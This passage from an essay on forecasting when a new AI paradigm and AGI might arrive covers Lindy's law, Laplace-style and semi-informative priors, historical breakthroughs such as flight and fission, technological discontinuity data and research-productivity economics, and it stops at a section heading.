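Byrnes defended a similar figure on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025. Another user had put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%, and had added that even if someone soon discovered the paradigm beyond language models, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to AGI in seven years.

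Byrnes agrees that language models will not become AGI, so he objected only to this last claim. He asked the user to imagine hearing in 2018 that an approach found in one or two obscure papers would be solving International Math Olympiad problems seven years later. The prediction would have sounded absurd, because AI could not yet pass an eighth-grade science test. He thought it reasonable to start from about even odds that a new approach could go from obscure papers to AGI in seven years. He later said he would not have replied if the user had written "<20%". The two figures are consistent if the second also includes the wait for the new idea. Spreading probability evenly over Byrnes's range gives an 18% chance of AGI within seven years.

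The user answered that language models had already had their seven years and were still not AGI. Other starting points also give much longer times. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was invented about 40 years before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. The user also said that funding for unusual ideas was hard to get, although LeCun's and Silver's companies have each raised more than $1 billion since then.

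Part of the disagreement was about when to start counting. Byrnes accepted that an approach takes much longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence, but he was counting from its last obscure paper, after which people start to notice the approach. The right approach might already be ten years old.

The user eventually explained that 0.1% was the overall probability of AGI by 2032, and that the claim about a new paradigm rested on an intuition from watching AI progress. The user also called the chance that someone has already found the right idea "basically unknowable". If that chance is unknown, an overall probability below 0.1% requires near certainty that the idea could not become AGI by 2032, and the user had only an intuition to support that. Byrnes's "under 20%" is much easier to defend.

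### The survey on brain emulation

In the same exchange, the forum user described a slower route in which scientists emulate a mouse brain around 2065 and a human brain around 2125. These dates come from *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), which reports a late-2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. The survey defined a whole-brain emulation as a digital version of a brain that copies its internal workings closely enough to behave indistinguishably from the original. The table gives the median answers.

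| Species | 10% confident by | 50% confident by | 90% confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a tiny worm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The exact years are not very reliable. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the other neuroscientists responded, about a quarter of respondents did not finish, and participants had to choose from a list with few dates after 2095.

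The survey dates are also for a harder task than the one Byrnes forecasts. An emulation has to reproduce the memories and habits of a particular brain, while a brain-like AGI would start with none and learn its own. An emulated human brain would be a human-level AI even if every other approach failed, so the survey dates are better read as an upper bound on how long human-level AI will take than as a competing forecast.

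The survey does raise a problem for his idea that the neuroscience literature will quickly supply any missing details. *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections in the 1980s, yet the median neuroscientist does not expect a working emulation until about 2045. That map has not been enough to show how the nervous system works. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also found that 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, but found no consensus on which physical details someone would have to measure to read a memory.

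## Estimating the wait for an undiscovered idea

LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes estimate the discovery time W from the problems they think remain. A forecaster with no opinion about what is missing can instead use how long people have been searching, or how often comparable ideas have appeared. The resulting median wait can be four years or nearly four centuries, depending mostly on which past events the forecaster counts.

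### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule that the longer something has already lasted, the longer it will probably go on. For W, the thing that lasts is the gap since the last comparable advance. If that advance came T years ago, the usual version is

P(wait ≤ x) = x / (x + T)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next, an argument that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made famous. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the last advance was T years ago, a wait of at most x years means the whole gap is at most T + x years, so the share already passed is at least T/(T + x). The probability of that is 1 − T/(T + x), which equals x/(x + T).

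Alexander applied the rule to AI in Astral Codex Ten. He used two values of T, the nine years since the transformer appeared and the sixteen years since modern deep learning did. The formula gives a 25% chance by T/3, a 50% chance by T and a 75% chance by 3T.

| Last comparable advance | T | 25% chance within | Median wait | 75% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 53% |
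| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 38% |

By his estimate, someone who thinks AGI needs another idea as big as deep learning should therefore give that idea a 25% chance of being discovered within about five years. The table gives medians because the distribution's upper end is so long that the average wait is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, instead defines Lindy's law by the average remaining lifetime. If the average wait is nine years, the median is only 3.7 years.

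Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed a Pareto distribution, a curve of the same family, for the time until researchers have a clear path to AGI. That moment is close to the end of W. *New Paper*, the announcement from their institute, MIRI, says that such a curve should shift attention toward short-term strategies. A bell curve with a median of 16 years and a standard deviation of 6 gives about a 3% chance of success in the first five years, while Lindy's law with the same median gives 24%.

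Some readers of Astral Codex Ten doubted the method. One called it "one datapoint removed from Making Shit Up". Another noticed that someone who uses it to correctly predict a revolution in eight years will, seven years later, predict a wait of fifteen more. A third replied with the example of a video game in which a monster sometimes drops a rare item, but the player doesn't know how often. The longer the player goes without the item, the rarer it probably is, so the estimate of the remaining wait should grow.

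The critic accepted this for cases of complete ignorance, but said that AI is not one of them because earlier advances have known dates. If a bus runs every 20 minutes, someone who has waited 17 minutes should expect it soon. But advances in AI have not come at regular intervals. Taking Alexander's "1950s" as 1955, the gaps between the steps on his list are 12, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* rejected the assumption that we are asking at a random point in the search for AGI. When a field is growing, more of the people who ask when AGI will come live near the end of the search. If their number doubles at a steady pace, about half of them will live within one doubling time of the end, so the typical wait is short. But anyone who asked in 1990 could have reasoned the same way and would have been wrong.

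### Counting past advances

A forecaster can use more than one past advance by assuming a constant hazard rate, which is the same chance every year that a new one arrives. The rate h is the number of advances divided by the number of years, and

P(wait ≤ x) = 1 − e^(−hx)

If the discovery rate is a constant h per year, the median wait is about 0.69/h years. Alexander's list has five advances in the 71 years after its first entry, which gives a rate of about 7% a year and a median wait of about 10 years. Other ways of counting from the same list give very different estimates.

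| Advances counted | Number | Chance per year | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step after the first neural networks | 5 in 71 years | 7.0% | 10 years | 51% |
| The same, without human feedback and chain of thought | 3 in 71 years | 4.2% | 16 years | 34% |
| Only the steps after deep learning | 3 in 16 years | 19% | 4 years | 85% |
| Only deep learning itself | 1 in 71 years | 1.4% | 49 years | 13% |

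The choice of row should depend on how far the forecaster thinks AGI must depart from current methods. The third row is reasonable for a change like the better memory Hassabis describes. The second row better fits LeCun's break from language models, and the fourth fits a replacement for deep learning.

These figures treat the rate as known, although one or three events say little about it. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, allow for this with the formula

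P(wait ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + x/T)^(−k)

where k is the number of advances, including the one that starts the clock, and T is the time since that first one. With k = 1 the formula becomes Lindy's law. This explains why a Lindy forecast gets longer as the years pass. The hazard rate itself stays constant, but a long silence is evidence that it was low all along. With all six of Alexander's steps the median is 8.7 years, close to the 10 in the table.

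Sevilla and Erdil used large earthquakes in Chile to test how much the choice of list affects the estimate. The chance of another within seven and a half years was 52% using only the latest earthquake, 62% using the latest three and 56% using fourteen since 1906. These estimates are close in large part because everyone agrees on which earthquakes reached magnitude 8. AI paradigms have no comparable scale, and the estimates in the table above range from 13% to 85%.

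### Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

A forecaster could also ignore the advances and count only failures, since nobody has yet built AGI. Under a rule devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). If each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of AI research, counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The chance of AGI was then 1/66 for the next year and 20% by 2036.

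Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, gives this calculation in order to criticize it. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, the people at Dartmouth would have had to expect AGI within a year with a probability of 50%, and within ten years with a probability of 91%. The second figure becomes 99% if each trial lasts a month. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster set the starting odds:

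chance in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

- N is 1 divided by the first-trial probability, the chance of success at the very first attempt.
- n is the number of failed trials so far.
- v, the number of "virtual successes", sets how strongly each failure lowers the estimate. A smaller v lowers it faster.

Davidson usually sets v to 1. The chance of success within the next m trials is then m/(N + n + m − 1), which is Lindy's law with T replaced by N + n − 1. His central choice for N is 300, so his forecast from 2020 is the same as if people had been looking for AGI for 363 years instead of 64. This gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

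He chose N by comparing AGI with other goals that scientific fields have pursued, with technologies that transformed society and with mathematical conjectures. He calls all of these comparisons weak and favors values from 100 to 1,000, which put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 9% (N = 100) and 1.5% (N = 1,000). The start date matters less. With N = 300, moving it to 2000, about when computing power comparable to a brain became affordable, raises the chance to only 4.8%, and moving it back to 1650 lowers it to 2.3%.

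The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also counted every 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the computing power of the largest training run, as a trial. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials.

| One trial is | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

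Tom Davidson's combined estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. He calculated that this estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Counting calendar years alone gives 70 failures by 2026 and a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI in the next ten years.

The computing version is harder to update. Davidson cautiously assumed that the largest training run would grow about 2,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. GPT-4, released in 2023, took nearly 70 times as much computing to train as GPT-3. Because each trial is a percentage increase in computing, that jump covered more than half the trials he expected in sixteen years. The extra failures lower the estimate, but a faster pace also means more trials in the next decade, which raises it.

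Davidson deliberately excluded everything AI systems have achieved, so the proofs of 2026 don't affect his numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected more fundamentally that a "first trial" for AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Restating that probability as a waiting time makes it easier to understand, but it is still a guess. With v = 1, for example, choosing N = 300 means expecting a 50% chance of success within 299 years.

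Davidson's and Alexander's estimates differ widely even with a generous guess for N. Davidson's figures cover the whole time to AGI, so a forecaster who wants W alone should use a smaller N. But even Laplace's rule, which sets N at 2, gives only a 12% chance for the next ten years, against 53% from Lindy's law with T = 9. Most of the difference comes from starting the clock in 1956 instead of 2017. Alexander treats the missing idea as the next in a series, so he counts the transformer as a success and restarts the clock. If language models are a dead end, the transformer was not a step toward AGI, and there is less reason to restart the clock.

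The two also disagree about the direction of the error. Alexander considers Lindy's law an upper bound on the wait because the number of researchers is growing. Davidson thinks this kind of reasoning tends to give waits that are too short. For example, it predicts that a month-old building will stand for only one more month, though most buildings last much longer. His objection is strongest when little time has passed compared with the wait people expected at the start. Nine years is longer than three of the five gaps on Alexander's list, so the objection has limited force here.

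### Ideas missing from the list

People often can't tell which ideas are paradigms until years later. One reader of Astral Codex Ten left an AI doctoral program in 2016, believing that deep learning was a fad. Something published in 2024 may look as important in 2035 as the transformer does now. If so, today's T is too large and the forecast is too late. The forecast can also be too early, because the list of paradigms may include small recent steps but leave out similar ones from the 1980s. Forecasters can't remove this problem, but they can decide how big the missing idea is before choosing the list, and they can average over several lists.

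Alexander's list also contains only steps that led to today's chatbots, so it omits approaches that flourished and then faded, such as the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. Adding them would raise the estimated rate of new paradigms but lower the estimated chance that any given one leads to AGI. If new paradigms arrive at a rate h and each has a chance c of being the right one, the right one arrives at a rate h × c. With h at 7% a year, lowering c from 1 to one half raises the median wait from 10 years to 20. Sutton, LeCun and Chollet have incompatible ideas about what is missing, which is a reason to keep c well below 1.

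### Several ideas in sequence

AGI may need two new ideas, and the second may depend on the first. To get the total wait, take each date on which the first idea could arrive and multiply its probability by the chance that the second follows in the time left, then add up the results. If both waits follow Lindy's law with the same T and are independent, the sum for x = zT years is

P(W₁ + W₂ ≤ x) = z/(z + 2) − 2·ln(1 + z)/(z + 2)²

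The table uses T = 9.

| Ideas needed | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Two, with both searches starting now | 9 years | 22 years | 28% |
| Two, one after the other | 12 years | 28 years | 20% |

Adding the two medians gives 18 years, but the median wait for both ideas is 28 years. Needing a second idea reduces the chances of an early arrival most, so Alexander's estimate of a 25% chance within three years depends on one idea being enough.

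Davidson found an even steeper drop using Laplace's rule. If a problem has been unsolved since 1956, the chance of solving it by 2036 is 20%. For two independent problems it is 4%, and for three it is 0.8%. He considers independence an aggressive assumption, because the calculation would treat the last three problems as no easier even if researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000. When he instead assumed nothing about how many steps were left, and kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years the same, a model with several steps agreed with the simple one to within a factor of two after about fifty years. These long waits therefore depend on claiming to know that several separate ideas are missing, as LeCun's list of parts implies.

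### An idea that already exists

All of these formulas assume that nobody has the idea yet. If there is a chance r that it already exists in workable form, Lindy's law becomes

P(W ≤ x) = r + (1 − r) · x/(x + T)

With T = 9 and r = 25%, the median falls from 9 years to 4.5. Alexander expects that if scaling stopped working, labs would spend a few months trying proposals they already have. Getting an existing idea to work could take much longer, since backpropagation was about 40 years old when the deep-learning boom began. A forecaster who sets r high because many candidate ideas are already published should also allow more years for S.

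## Breakthroughs outside AI as a guide to the wait

AI has had too few big ideas for us to infer much about how long the next one will take. Other fields offer more cases, and forecasters use them to argue that experts can't predict a breakthrough or that a simple idea can go unnoticed for decades. But people mostly remember cases with a surprising ending, so surveys that include the unsurprising ones are a better guide.

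### The nuclear chain reaction

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech the next day and soon thought of a way to do it. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus, and the reaction would keep itself going.

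Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, and for several years he looked at the wrong ones. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realized within weeks that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's team started the first working reactor, the Chicago pile, on December 2, 1942. The discovery of fission came five years after Szilard's idea, and the first reactor took four more. The first full-scale nuclear power station opened in 1956.

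The case shows that an expert's dismissal can be weak evidence. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that every other method would fail too. Someone who concludes that AGI is far away because language models are a dead end makes the same mistake. However, physicists who dismissed cold fusion in 1989 were right, and few people tell that story as a lesson about experts.

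### Powered flight

Flight is closer to AGI in one respect, because people knew from birds that it was possible. George Cayley sketched a machine with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799, but nobody built a successful one for another century. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of his time, wrote in 1896 that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any form of flight but ballooning. The New York Times suggested on October 9, 1903, that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew 69 days later.

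Kelvin and the newspaper were outsiders, but Wilbur Wright did little better. He was building gliders in 1901 and knew the open problems as well as anyone, yet he later recalled telling his brother that year that people would not fly for fifty years.

Some forecasters also use flight to argue that AI researchers don't need to understand the brain. A bird is complicated and efficient because it also had to grow, heal and live on seeds. Engineers could ignore most of this and build a simpler, less efficient machine that still flew. Cameras and solar panels also do the work of eyes and leaves without copying them. By the same reasoning, the complexity of the brain is almost no evidence that AGI will be hard to build.

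The failure of Samuel Langley, the Wrights' main rival, is a problem for a stronger version of the argument, that AGI should come soon after computers match the brain because flight came almost as soon as engines were powerful enough for their weight. Langley had a 52-horsepower engine and $50,000 of government money, while the Wrights had a 12-horsepower engine and spent less than $1,000 of their own. His 1903 machine fell into the Potomac River twice. The Wrights had spent years on gliders and wind-tunnel tests, learning how to control an aircraft.

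The computing figures support the same conclusion. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about as much computation as the 3×10²³ operations that one of Byrnes's commenters allowed for a human lifetime. If that figure is roughly right, AI has had enough computing power, its equivalent of an engine, for six years. If AGI still needs a new paradigm, the missing idea is therefore more like control than like the engine, and the amount of computing power available is little help in predicting when someone will find it.

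### Fusion power

Pessimists about the wait usually cite fusion. The Sun shows that it is possible, and physicists fused heavy hydrogen in the laboratory in 1934 and in a bomb in 1952. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet using 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. No power station sells electricity from fusion yet.

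Fusion researchers have known since the 1950s roughly how hot and dense the fuel has to be and for how long. They have spent seventy years learning to hold it in that state, using machines that take a decade or more to build. ITER, the largest, has been under construction in France since 2010, and its managers now plan to start research in 2034. Fusion is therefore a warning that the scale-up time S can be long, since most of the delay has not come from waiting for a new idea.

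The warning is serious if LeCun is right that matching the brain takes at least 100,000 GPUs. It is much weaker if Byrnes is right that ten chips and a couple of weeks would be enough, because researchers could then make dozens of failed attempts in a year.

### Simple ideas that came late

Byrnes uses another group of cases to answer the objection that someone would already have found a much better AI paradigm if one existed. He associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly continuous progress. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier, but he gives a few exceptions, including the "torpedo" baseball bat, suitcases with wheels, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

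The chain reaction fits better than his "arguably" suggests. Fermi's team bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 but thought the products were new heavy elements, and it took physicists over four years to interpret the results correctly.

Wheeled suitcases are a weaker example. Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, applied for a patent on one in 1970, and the airline pilot Robert Plath designed the upright version with a long handle in 1987. Inventors had put wheels on luggage decades earlier but found few buyers, so the delay was mostly due to weak demand. The torpedo bat, which has more wood where players usually hit the ball, became famous in 2025, after more than a century of professional baseball. Hitters earn millions, so people had a reason to look for better bats, but its advantage is probably small.

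Bitcoin is the best of the commercial examples. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described it in October 2008, and its total value later passed a trillion dollars. Most of its parts, such as digital signatures, linked timestamps and puzzles that take computing power to solve, existed by 1997, but it took another eleven years for someone to combine them in the right way. Few people were looking for that combination, though, because hardly anyone knew how much a currency without a bank would be worth.

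Byrnes's example from science is Judea Pearl's account of causation. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew causal diagrams with arrows in 1921, but most statisticians ignored them. In 1995 Pearl published about a page of rules for working out from such a diagram when data can show the effect of an action. Byrnes expects the brain's algorithm to be similar, a compact idea that clever people missed for decades. Many statisticians and economists prefer another framework, though, and would dispute that Pearl ended their confusion.

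### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2025, Byrnes imagined someone objecting that companies would surely have solved the Riemann hypothesis if they had spent billions on it, as they had on AI. He replied that they might have, "but not necessarily".

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after volunteers confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo also found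 no errors.

The imagined objector now looks partly right. Companies spent billions and the hypothesis was settled, although the money went to general-purpose AI. Nobody has tested whether spending the same sum on mathematicians would have worked. The $1 million prize had been on offer since 2000, so the case still shows that a prize and the promise of great fame can fail to produce a solution for a long time. But it is no longer evidence that such problems stay unsolved despite heavy spending on AI.

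So far the proof is also not the short, elegant kind Byrnes had in mind. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's draft explanation was 265 pages long as of November 22 and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Someone may yet find a short proof, but for now the case better fits Greenblatt's expectation that the first version of a new method will be bloated and later versions much leaner.

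### How often technologies jump

To find out how common abrupt advances are, the research group AI Impacts collected historical data on 38 measures of technological progress, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, measures each jump by how many years early the new record came:

jump = (new record − last record) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last record

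If the last record was 600 units five years ago and progress had been 2 units a year, a new record of 800 is a jump of 200 ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump of at least ten years. Twelve contained a jump of at least a hundred years that was clearly outside the earlier trend, and ten events produced all of these larger jumps.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
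|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
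| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

The size of each jump depends on how the researchers extended the earlier trend. Ships had been growing faster and faster, and if the trend includes that acceleration, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

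Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor clearly came from a recent scientific discovery. In several other cases an existing technology crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aircraft got faster every year after 1903 but did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were four times as fast as the best liner. Someone tracking aircraft could have predicted the jump, though it would have astonished anyone who tracked only ships. If a new AI paradigm improves in the same way, with little effect on the usual benchmarks, its arrival will look sudden to people who follow only language models.

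On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 1% per decade. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for a typical technology is probably lower. This rate is a poor estimate of the chance of a new paradigm, because a paradigm can arrive without a jump that large. Chess programs improved smoothly. AlexNet, which started the deep-learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, so a count of hundred-year jumps would leave it out.

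The survey gives some support to Christiano's objection. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Jumps seem more common in features than in measures of how well a technology does its main job, which people usually put most of their effort into improving. Grace leaves open whether effort explains the difference. If it does, a sudden leap in general AI ability is less likely now than when the field was small.

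Nuclear weapons are the exception that most resembles Byrnes's scenario. Explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times better than the best earlier explosives. Grace points out that by the time physicists understood the bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A new paradigm found today would arrive in a similar situation, because the data centers for scaling it already exist.

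Superconductors show how fast progress can be without a project on that scale. A 1957 theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached that limit, the next year another passed 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was around 125. Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, also reports, without having checked it rigorously, that the first version of a technology is almost always of little practical use but that improvement after that is very quick.

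### How long conjectures stay open

The AI Impacts survey measures the size of breakthroughs, not the wait for them. For the wait, the closest systematic evidence comes from mathematics. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, with the dates when people proposed and settled them, and updated the list in 2020. Many were still open, and leaving them out would have made the typical wait look too short. Bergal therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts an open conjecture as a failure for every year up to the present. The result closely fits

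share still open after t years = 2^(−t/117)

Half of the mathematical conjectures are still open after 117 years. This implies a 0.6% chance of a solution each year and about 6% in ten years. The chance doesn't fall as a conjecture gets older, so Lindy's law, which assumes that it does, would be too pessimistic about the oldest ones.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could not rule out a constant 1% chance per year that a conjecture is proved. That rate would mean an average wait of 100 years, a median of 69 and a 10% chance of proof within ten years. They thought the data too sparse to support a firm conclusion, mainly because growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true pattern. Bergal's list also depends on what people remember. Old conjectures may be better known if they were solved, which would make the wait look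 too short, but hard conjectures may be more famous than easy ones, which would make it look too long.

Both studies ended before AI systems could prove major theorems. Bergal's formula gave the Riemann hypothesis only about a 0.8% chance of being proved in the 17 months after Byrnes wrote about it. One unlikely event cannot refute the formula, but this one was caused by a new tool that the data could not include. Historical rates are probably now too low for any problem where such tools help.

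### Which cases are comparable to AGI

A breakthrough in another field is more comparable to AGI if people had proof beforehand that it was possible, as the human cortex provides for AGI. Without such proof, people may be searching for something that doesn't exist. It also matters whether people know what is missing. If they do, most of the remaining wait is engineering. Otherwise, the answer can come with little warning or not for a century. Money matters because people find easy ideas sooner when many would profit from them. When experiments cost little, many people can try, and fail often.

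| Case | Known to be possible? | Missing piece | Money at stake | Cheap experiments? | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | No | Unknown | Little before 1939 | Yes, until the pile | 5 years from idea to fission |
| Powered flight | Yes, birds | Partly known | Modest | Yes | 104 years from Cayley's design |
| Fusion power | Yes, the Sun | Mostly known | Large | No | Over 70 years so far |
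| Wheeled suitcase | Yes | None | Few people looking | Yes | Decades |
| Bitcoin | No | A combination of known parts | Few people looking | Yes | About 11 years |
| Pearl's causal rules | No | Unknown | Little | Yes | 74 years from Wright's diagrams |
| Riemann hypothesis | No | Unknown | $1 million | Yes | 167 years |
| High-temperature superconductors | No, theory seemed to forbid them | Unknown | Modest | Yes | 75 years from the first superconductor |
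| New AI paradigm | Yes, the brain | Disputed | Very large | Disputed | 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop |

The suitcase is not a useful comparison because nothing was missing. Bitcoin and the torpedo bat show that a profitable idea can be overlooked, which is enough for Byrnes to answer the claim that a new paradigm would already exist. But they are poor guides to how long he should expect to wait, because the search for that paradigm now attracts billions of dollars. Pearl's rules are useful only as an example of a simple idea that was hard to see. Mathematical conjectures have the right kind of uncertainty about what is missing, but some of them are false, so their waits should be longer than the wait for something the brain already does.

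Flight is the closest match to the search for AGI. Its pioneers knew it was possible, could run cheap experiments and only partly understood what they needed. The main difference is that far more people are now working on AGI, with far more money. The chain reaction and the superconductors match less well, since nobody knew beforehand that either was possible, but they show how quickly a field can move once it finds what it was missing.

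In these three cases the wait for the missing piece ranged from 5 to 104 years, depending partly on the starting date chosen. That range is too wide to help in choosing between Byrnes's 5 to 25 years and a much later date. The time from each breakthrough to a later milestone varied less. It was one year from the first ceramic superconductor to one that worked at three times the temperature, four years from fission to a reactor, and sixteen from the first flight to a nonstop Atlantic crossing.

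## How many researchers and how much money are looking

The historical rates in the last two sections mostly give every year of searching equal weight, although only a handful of people worked on AI in 1956. If more researchers find ideas sooner, the discovery time W should be shorter than those rates imply. Economists have found that adding researchers helps, but that most fields need more and more of them to keep making progress at the same pace.

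### The standard model of research

Most of this work uses a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth of ideas per year = δ · L^λ · A^φ

- L is the number of researchers, or a broader measure of effort that includes money and computing.
- A is the stock of ideas so far. In practice, economists measure something that ideas improve, such as the density of computer chips.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
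- λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them repeat each other's work.
- φ says whether ideas get harder to find. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the easy ones run out.

As long as φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth in A. Steady growth requires a growing workforce:

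growth rate of A = r × growth rate of L, where r = λ / (1 − φ)

Suppose a new paradigm arrives each time a field's knowledge grows by some fixed proportion. Paradigms then arrive at regular intervals if the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, and they arrive faster only if that growth rate rises. Doubling the workforce once and then keeping it the same size speeds up their arrival only temporarily.

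### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research effort and its results across the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In an earlier 2017 working paper, they estimated that total research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same pace.

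The working paper also shows how much fields differ. Chips have the mildest diminishing returns in the paper, with r equal to about 5, and chip research needed so many more researchers because demand for better chips kept growing. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling steeply, so progress in a young field may get easier for a while.

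Researchers have since estimated r for software and AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has its best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers log every test of a proposed change. For other fields, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) had to rely on average rates of progress and counts of authors. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) first used counts of papers in three areas of AI, then OpenAI's staff and computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) did a similar calculation for the leading companies.

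| Field | Measure of effort | Returns to research, r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Research spending | 0.25 to 0.32 | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | Authors | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 0.5 to 3.7 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Three areas of AI | Papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill |
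| Language models at OpenAI | Staff and computing | about 0.96 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Leading AI companies | Staff and computing | about 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |

The ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning are 90% intervals, while the range for three areas of AI covers central estimates. The OpenAI figure follows from Ho and Whitfill's inputs. Each year, software efficiency roughly tripled, while spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two thirds of the effort, total effort grew slightly faster than efficiency.

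Progress has therefore kept up with effort much better in AI than in the economy as a whole. But all the AI estimates cover improvements to methods that already work, such as reaching the same accuracy with less computing. Nobody has measured r for new paradigms, and a field can be very productive at refining one approach without getting closer to the next one.

### From effort to a chance per year

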